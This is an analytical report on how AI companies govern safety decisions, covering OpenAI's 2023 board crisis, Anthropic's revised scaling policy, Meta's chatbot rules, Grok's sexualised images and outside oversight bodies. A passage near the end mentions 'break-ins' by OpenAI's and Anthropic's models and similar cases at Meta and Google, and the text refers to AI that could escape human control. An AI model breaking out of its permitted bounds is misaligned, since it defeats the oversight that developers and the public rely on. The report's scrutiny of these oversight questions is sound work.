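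Relations had worsened in October 2023, when Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Toner has said that he then lied to other directors to get her off the board. McCauley testified that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to go, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A chief executive may reasonably complain about a director, but using false statements to remove one interferes with the board's ability to supervise him.

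Murati said her complaint was about Altman "creating chaos" and had nothing to do with safety. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. So the board did not dismiss him over a particular model. But McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him, and they could hardly judge whether a model was safe to release if they could not trust what he told them about its review.

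Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two directors were Altman himself and Brockman. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. With all nine seats filled, the four would have needed a fifth vote for a majority.

### Five days in November

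| Date in 2023 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Four directors sign the dismissal and name Murati interim chief executive | Field |
| Friday 17 November | The directors tell Altman in a video call | Piedmont Exedra |
| Sunday 19 November | The directors stand by their decision and choose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati | Field |
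| Monday 20 November | Employees threaten in a letter to leave for Microsoft; Murati is the first to sign, and Sutskever signs too | Field |
| Tuesday 21 November | Altman returns, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board | Piedmont Exedra |

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them to work under Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had a plan for this within 24 hours of the dismissal, The American Bazaar reported. Venture capital investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees owned OpenAI shares that could have lost much of their value in the crisis.

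Money was not the only reason employees supported Altman's return. Campbell, who worked on AI safety and had joined because of OpenAI's mission, testified that she supported it because she thought it was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. She also told the court that, in her opinion, the approach to safety at Musk's company, xAI, was probably worse than OpenAI's, though she was not comparing the two companies' records. This makes her criticism of OpenAI harder to dismiss as partisan.

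Murati gave much the same reason. She had criticised Altman's management since at least 2022, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that the company would probably have collapsed if she had not acted quickly.

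The danger was real, given how many people were ready to leave, but it came largely from the reaction to the dismissal, which Murati influenced. Toner testified that Murati never seemed interested in telling her staff how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Fewer people might have signed the letter if Murati had explained and defended the dismissal on the first day, though nobody can know whether that would have been enough.

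### The new board and the safety teams

D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat. Altman and his allies asked Nadella for his views on who should join the new board. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him, according to GeekWire. Even so, Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman both had a say in choosing the directors who would oversee the company and its chief executive. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

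The departing directors had made an independent investigation a condition of leaving. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, which cleared Altman but briefed two of the new directors orally and produced no written report, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of The New Yorker's investigation. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was the firm's failure to tell the public what had happened. Without a written report, outsiders could not see how the investigators had weighed the directors' accusations or whether they had examined all of them.

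In 2024, OpenAI closed two teams that worked on long-term safety. One of them, the Superalignment team, studied how to keep very capable AI under human control. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that managers had not given the team the resources they had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team soon afterwards. Altman replied that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it.

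That same month OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The Sun Journal reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week despite complaints from employees. The employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed at how the company had treated its new safety procedures.

Campbell belonged to the other team, AGI Readiness, which considered the risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. She testified that OpenAI told the team late in 2024 that it would be closed. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, which OpenAI got through deals with Microsoft. She answered that commercial products needed that computing power but the mission did not necessarily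 need it.

With these closures, OpenAI lost two groups whose main job was to think about dangers beyond the next product. This happened within about a year of the company losing the directors most likely to ask those groups for advice. OpenAI may have continued some of the work by moving people and projects elsewhere, and a board with Toner and McCauley on it might not have prevented the closures.

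### What the verdict settles

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's suit after less than two hours of deliberation. All nine jurors agreed that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years, Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk had filed in 2024. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

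The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal.

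The verdict does not establish whether what the former directors said about Altman was true. A decision on the merits might not have done so either, because Musk's claims concerned the use of a charity's assets. The jury could have decided those claims without determining who reviewed GPT-4 Turbo or whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits should be run. He said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says it needs none, even if the model proves safe. But he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, and Murati's testimony contradicts one of them, so his view is more useful as a general standard for directors than as a judgement on Altman.

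### Legal control and practical control

The rules let OpenAI's directors dismiss Altman, but they lacked practical control over him because the company could not keep working if they did. Although he had no majority of votes, the employees, the main investor and the supply of computing power were all likely to go with him. Altman told the court that OpenAI's founders had not wanted artificial general intelligence to be "under the control of any one person". The rules they wrote prevented this in law but could not stop hundreds of people from tying their future to his.

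The directors lacked reliable information long before they dismissed Altman. They learned about ChatGPT from social media, about the India test from a conversation after a meeting, and about the executives' complaints from Sutskever. By the time they had enough evidence to act, Toner said, they could no longer believe what Altman told them, which left few options short of dismissing him. If the deployment safety board had reported directly to the directors, they could have corrected a false statement within days and with little disruption. OpenAI's board later created a Safety and Security Committee with the power to delay releases.

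Former employees also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he signed one only to keep his shares. Altman said in 2024 that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.

The directors also gave the public almost no explanation. Their announcement said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees the next day that the decision had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's safety practices, and Shear then denied that it was about a specific disagreement over safety. Nadella testified that he never received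 "a specific answer" about the reasons, and called the attempt "amateur city", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*.

The directors may have had a good reason to say little, since much of their evidence came from executives who still worked at OpenAI, and publishing it could have exposed those executives. But employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not explain their decision. A short list of dated incidents, or a promise to give the evidence to an independent investigator within a week, would have given employees some basis for judging the decision.

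Choosing Murati as interim chief executive made sense only if she supported the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, but the directors were counting on her to do that. Within three days they had replaced her with an outsider whom few employees knew, and employees also complained about that in their letter. Before signing anything, the directors should have found out whether Murati would publicly defend them. Asking her would have risked a leak, but they lost her support anyway.

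Better preparation would not have removed the pressure from Microsoft. In an ordinary dispute, employees who resign in protest give up their salaries and must look for work. Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's employees threaten to leave while expecting to do the same job with the same colleagues. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the directors would have had full legal control of a company with about 70 employees. Murati told Altman in a text message that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but they eventually gave way.

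There is a reasonable case that the directors were right to reinstate Altman. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, he would have continued his work at a company whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders, and the nonprofit's safety mission would have bound almost nobody. But his return showed later boards, at OpenAI and elsewhere, that a popular chief executive can survive a lawful dismissal. It probably also made employees less willing to take concerns to directors, since most of the directors who had listened were gone.

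Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One failure, made worse by avoidable mistakes, does not prove that about every company, but even a well-prepared board would have faced the same pressure from an investor with billions of dollars at stake and employees whose savings depended on the company's value. A regulator with the power to order a safety review would not have needed the staff's loyalty to get one.

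During the crisis, Anthropic's customers and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's legal structure is different, but directors who wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei would still need reliable information, reasons they could state publicly, a successor the staff would accept, and enough employees willing to stay.

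## How have safety decisions gone at Anthropic, Meta and xAI?

No board is known to have tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk over AI safety, so the evidence on how these founders use their power comes from more ordinary decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, for each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop it, and what happened afterwards. Without such records, outsiders have to reconstruct decisions from published policies, lawsuits and the accounts of current and former staff.

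### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic said it would need stronger safeguards if a model reached a given level of capability. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce them in time, as GovAI explains. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors and measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

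Anthropic worried that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped, but it also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

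Holden Karnofsky, the staff member who worked most closely on the policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had pushed for the change for about a year and led the drafting. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board that had to approve the new version. Anthropic's announcement gives the company's reasons but not the views of the directors or the trustees. Karnofsky reports a fair amount of discussion among staff about whether the new safety goals, which are public but not binding, would be as powerful as the old commitments.

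Karnofsky's strongest argument is that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, potentially for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

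The problem he describes is a conflict of interest. Anthropic could have addressed it by keeping the promise and letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it kept that decision for itself and removed the consequence of crossing the threshold. Karnofsky argues that pausing on unclear evidence would look like crying wolf, and an outsider would have had the same ambiguous tests to work with, but no financial interest in selling the model.

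Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also doubts that such a policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the old promise offered less protection than employees or policymakers who relied on it had been led to believe.

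Anthropic still promises to delay its own work if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic matches their standard. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition applies. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

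### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

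Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports. He had been there for only four months, and he did not accuse the company of overriding a particular safety recommendation. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

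His testimony is therefore much stronger evidence about the pressure inside the industry than about who decides what at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to praise the company and gave up money to criticise it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend) for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His statement about the lack of a plan is better evidence,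 because his team would be expected to have one.

Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one. He gave his own reasons, starting with how quickly AI had advanced since roughly the summer. Neither Coxon's resignation nor Hubinger's remarks is known to have changed a particular decision. Hubinger was at least able to publicly contradict the company's more reassuring messages while working there. Anthropic's policy is not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, whereas OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged raising them.

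### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement", which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of undercutting its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and racing to build AI that can improve itself, which the company warns could escape human control. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

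The signatories disagree about much else. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, wants AI development to slow down. Another, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), is the writer known as Beff Jezos, who wants it to speed up. Mint also lists Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and the economist Oliver Hart. Because such different people signed the statement, it is unlikely to express one faction's grievance. But most signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so their number adds little evidence about its decisions.

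Anthropic's documents confirm that it withdrew the promise to pause. Its prospectus also supports the accusation of racing. According to Mint, the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. By September, Claude was reportedly contributing more than 90% of the company's code. This shows that Anthropic is using AI to speed up its research and presents this to investors as an advantage, but not that managers ignored a warning from safety staff to do so.

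The Center's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York is harder to assess, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still seek a weaker version of it. Anthropic did ask for changes to one Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024, including limits on enforcement before any harm had occurred. It later said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed a different safety bill, SB 53, which became law.

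The Center has interests too, since its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI on safety. These ties do not affect whether the accusations are true, but a statement that criticised all the leading developers by the same standard would have been more informative than one about a single company.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei defended the company's record in general terms. He wrote that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He argued that being ahead lets the company pull competitors towards better practices, but acknowledged that it also speeds up the field.

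### What Anthropic gave up

Some of that restraint is easy to verify because both sides stated their positions in public. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government penalized the refusal by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and The National reported in November that the legal fight was still going on.

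In the same week, Anthropic's leaders withdrew one safety commitment in the new safety framework and kept another, at considerable cost, by refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic's competitors would have benefited if it alone had paused training, whereas the dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer could do with a model Anthropic had already built.

Anthropic also held back Mythos, its strongest model at the time, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company also describes its decision not to build image and video generators as a sacrifice, but this example is less persuasive, because an ordinary company might make the same choice to concentrate on its best products.

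On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

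Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. It adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to investors. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. It also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before the Center issued its statement, so the statement cannot have caused it.

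The delay's cost to the founders is unclear. Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the announcement, which added about $24 billion to the value of the founders' 1.67 billion shares and rights to shares. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may explain only part of the rise. But investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, and a founder who wants to look careful may sometimes profit from a short delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but argued that very low risk would require many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

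In all these cases the company's leaders chose to hold back, and no outsider could have forced them to. The founders' 50.1% vote cannot explain decisions made before the shares were listed, although it may make similar decisions easier to defend in future.

### Meta's chatbots and younger users

The most direct evidence of a founder overruling safety advice comes from Meta, because lawsuits have forced it to hand over internal documents. Massachusetts alleges that in 2020 Zuckerberg rejected a plan, supported by several senior executives, to ban camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the state, he said people wanted the filters and he had seen no data showing harm. Meta says it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. In 2021 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, asked for more staff to work on users' well-being, and the complaint alleges that Zuckerberg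 did not reply for months.

A similar dispute arose over AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages from early 2024, which New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit over children's safety. Meta's head of child safety policy had objected to letting adults create romantic companions that portrayed people under 18. Staff had also pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. One employee wrote that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, calling this a "Mark decision".

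The same documents show that Zuckerberg accepted some limits. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he said that companions should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romantic conversations with companions portrayed as minors. But he also wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed, according to the summary. Meta accused New Mexico of selecting documents to give a misleading picture, and pointed to the limits Zuckerberg had supported.

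The messages are better evidence than former employees' recollections, since staff wrote them at the time and did not expect the public to read them. But the remark about parental controls is second-hand, and a manager may have used Zuckerberg's name to end an argument. A state suing a company also has an incentive to quote the most damaging passages.

Zuckerberg shared responsibility for Meta's permissive rules with other people at the company. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal guide that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the guide. Meta confirmed that the guide was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Giving internal reviewers more power over Zuckerberg would not have helped, because the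 reviewers who should have objected had approved the guide. Meta's Oversight Board could not have intervened either, because chatbot design is not a content decision.

Meta later announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters while it worked on a new version. The suspension came nearly two years after staff had asked Meta to let parents turn the characters off, and it followed months of bad publicity and several lawsuits.

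In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times notes that for years the company had resisted shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he could defeat any proposal they made. He owns only 13% to 14% of the company, so his share of the largest possible payment is about $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion, and other shareholders bear the rest. The settlement shows how much the neglected issue could cost shareholders who had no power to make the company address it, though it is not a court's finding about who was right and does not show which of Zuckerberg's decisions caused harm.

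### xAI and Grok's images

In August 2025 xAI launched an image and video generator for its chatbot, Grok, with a "spicy" setting for sexual material. In late December, users of X, the social network xAI had bought earlier that year, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

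On 9 January 2026 the company restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and within a week it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that month. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement does not necessarily contradict the campaign group's estimate, because an image can be sexualised without showing nudity.

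The evidence about Musk's role comes mostly from anonymous sources. CNN reported in January that he had long opposed strict safeguards for Grok and, at a meeting before the scandal, was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. In February The Washington Post reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, and that xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If these accounts are right, xAI's leaders had heard about the danger before the images spread and had very few people working to prevent it.

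Three people who worked on safety or on Grok's behaviour, including the head of product safety, announced they were leaving around the time of the scandal. CNN did not establish that they were leaving because of disagreements about safeguards. A former employee told The Verge in February that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and another said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Musk's public complaints about overly cautious chatbots are consistent with these accounts, though former staff may have grievances.

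No documents comparable to Meta's have appeared, so it is unclear whether Musk rejected a specific proposal that would have prevented the images. He bears some responsibility either way, because he ran the company, controlled its votes and promoted the image generator himself. Once regulators became involved, the company took about two weeks to introduce restrictions that sounded effective, and it could presumably have introduced them before the launch.

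### Comparing the companies by type of control

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers on safety. The table uses grades from its Winter 2025 index, published in December 2025, rather than the Summer 2026 edition. These grades predate Anthropic's new framework and most of the Grok scandal. The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.

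| Developer | Grade | Score | Control when the panel graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | Founders ran the company but did not yet have the special 50.1% vote |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 | A nonprofit foundation appointed the directors |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | Two founders of the parent company had a majority together |
| xAI | D | 1.17 | One founder |
| Meta | D | 1.10 | One founder |

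The two companies that a single founder controls have the lowest scores, averaging 1.14 against 2.35 for the other three. Five companies are too few to rule out chance. Even if control had no effect on safety, there would be a one in ten chance that these two companies had the two lowest scores, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. A larger gap between the groups would not reduce that probability, since their scores already don't overlap.

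The comparison also depends on how one defines founder control. If Google DeepMind counts as founder-controlled, that group's average is 1.45, against 2.49 for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which had the highest score of all, would also count today because it now guarantees its founders a majority. Including it raises the group's average to 1.76 and leaves only OpenAI, at 2.31, for comparison.

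Even if the comparison included more companies, something other than control could explain the difference. Meta and xAI both run social networks, whose business depends on holding people's attention. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and they would probably have built a relatively careful company under other voting rules. The index also gives credit for publishing policies and test results, so it may favour companies that explain themselves well. The Institute is not detached, since its president, Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. Neither connection had an obvious effect on the grades.

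Incidents are not closely tied to the type of control a company has. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Meta and Google disclosed similar cases in August and September 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed its cases, which dated from May, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. A company can also hold back a model without a founder holding a majority of the votes. OpenAI, where no founder controls the votes, stopped the release of a model in September after its own researchers raised concerns.

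The evidence also makes some companies look worse than others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Courts have made Meta's private messages public, while most of what is known about Anthropic's decisions comes from documents it chose to publish or from employees who spoke openly. Anthropic's internal messages about the February revision might show a careful debate or an argument about money. A fair comparison would require the same kind of records from each company, including how many decisions changed after safety staff objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that number more informative than a count of the times a company stopped.

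Researchers could also compare one company before and after a change in control, since much of its business and culture would stay the same. Anthropic has just gone through such a change. If it published how it handled safety objections before and after November 2026, outsiders could begin to see whether the founders' guaranteed majority made a difference. Its new public shareholders and the rapid growth in its models' abilities would complicate the comparison.

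## What have outside experts achieved on boards, trusts and councils?

Executives at Anthropic, Meta and xAI can make most safety decisions without an outsider's consent. Several AI companies have nevertheless given outside experts a formal role. Some could only advise, while others have real power, but there is no public record of them using it to stop anything.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What they see | What they can decide | Company decisions they are known to have changed | Who could end it |
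|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council (2019) | Google | Nothing, since it closed before its first meeting | Nothing | None | Google |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Mostly the Board itself | Disputed posts, and Meta's answers to questions | Whether a post stays up | Many, on single posts | Meta, by ending its funding |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Safety processes, and reports it asks for | Whether to delay a release | None | The Foundation's board, though agreements with two states rely on the committee |
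| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Risk Reports and the decisions based on them | Who fills four of the seven board seats | None | Probably the founders and employees, voting together |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The board | Not public | Not public | None | The board |

### Google, Axon and DeepMind

In March 2019 Google announced a council of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. Schuett and colleagues write that Google closed the council a week later because of resistance to some of the members. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google had picked all the members and could close the council as soon as it became embarrassing.

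Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, had an ethics board that lasted three years. In 2022, without consulting the board, the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon put the project on hold within days, amid a public outcry. The resignations probably added to the pressure, but a board can use that tactic only once. The council that replaced the board gives feedback on a limited number of products.

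DeepMind's founders tried to protect their technology when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Neither company published the members' names, and there is no public record of any decision the board made. The founders then negotiated with Google for years to get a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one idea was a structure used by nonprofits, because the founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have insisted on published rules and named members.

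DeepMind later relied on an internal review committee. Schuett and colleagues credit the committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This example shows that a review body can influence a release, but an internal committee depends on the company in ways that outside experts do not.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, launched in 2019 after several crises, has the clearest record of changing a technology company's decisions. Its members hold no other position at the company, unlike the directors on OpenAI's safety committee, as heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* pointed out in 2024. The Board rules on whether Meta should remove or restore particular posts, and Meta must comply. By July 2026 it had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, according to Board members Yoshino and Lemos. The recommendations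 do not bind Meta, but by the Board's count the company has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

That percentage probably overstates the Board's influence. The Board counts the results itself, partial adoption can mean only a small change, and it is easier for a company to agree to explain a rule than to give up revenue. Outsiders can still check the figure because the Board publishes its decisions, but they can't make a similar check on OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust.

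Meta's Oversight Board cannot make binding decisions about how Meta designs its products or trains its AI models. It can consider AI-generated images in posts, and it can comment on wider policies, though Meta can reject that advice. In March 2026, for example, the Board warned of human rights risks in Meta's plan to expand Community Notes, a system of user-written corrections, worldwide.

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should learn from the Board before a disaster, and set out three requirements for effective oversight:

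- **Independence.** Besides making some binding decisions, the overseers should control their own membership and have funding that the company cannot take away.
- **Outside standards.** The company should not be able to change the rules whenever they become inconvenient. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law.
- **Openness.** The overseers should publish their decisions and reasons, and the company should reply in public.

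They also want members to have fixed, staggered terms and to be removable only for cause. They think Anthropic's trust falls short of these standards. They call it "genuinely innovative" but say it operates in "near-total opacity" and has not published its governing agreement. Its trustees serve one-year terms, so one who fell out with the others could lose the seat within a year without anyone having to give a reason.

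Their advice on funding, terms and publication would suit an AI company well, but the Board's way of working would be harder to copy. The Board usually rules after Meta has acted. Meta can restore a post in minutes, whereas a developer cannot recall stolen model weights. The Board can also apply human rights law, a standard that Meta did not write. No comparable body of law sets an acceptable chance of catastrophe for training a model, so an AI oversight body would have to set that limit itself or take it from the company's safety framework.

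### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has power over releases, which the Oversight Board lacks. The company formed it in 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. That September, it became an oversight committee of the board, Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had worked at Sony.

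Heise online questioned how the committee could be independent when all four members were also OpenAI directors. Directors share responsibility for the company's success, which could make them reluctant to delay an important product. But their board seats also gave them information and votes that outside advisers would not have had.

Accounts of the committee's power differ slightly. Fortune calls it a veto. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes an authority to halt releases, but also reports that Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision. The difference would matter if an executive refused a request, because a committee with a veto could block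 a release without the rest of the board's support.

The agreements OpenAI made with California and Delaware in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. The California agreement names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general.

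### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models for the US government.

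Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, so neither he nor Kolter, the committee's two AI researchers, can vote there. Both have votes on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors, but replacing directors is a slow way to prevail in a dispute over a release.

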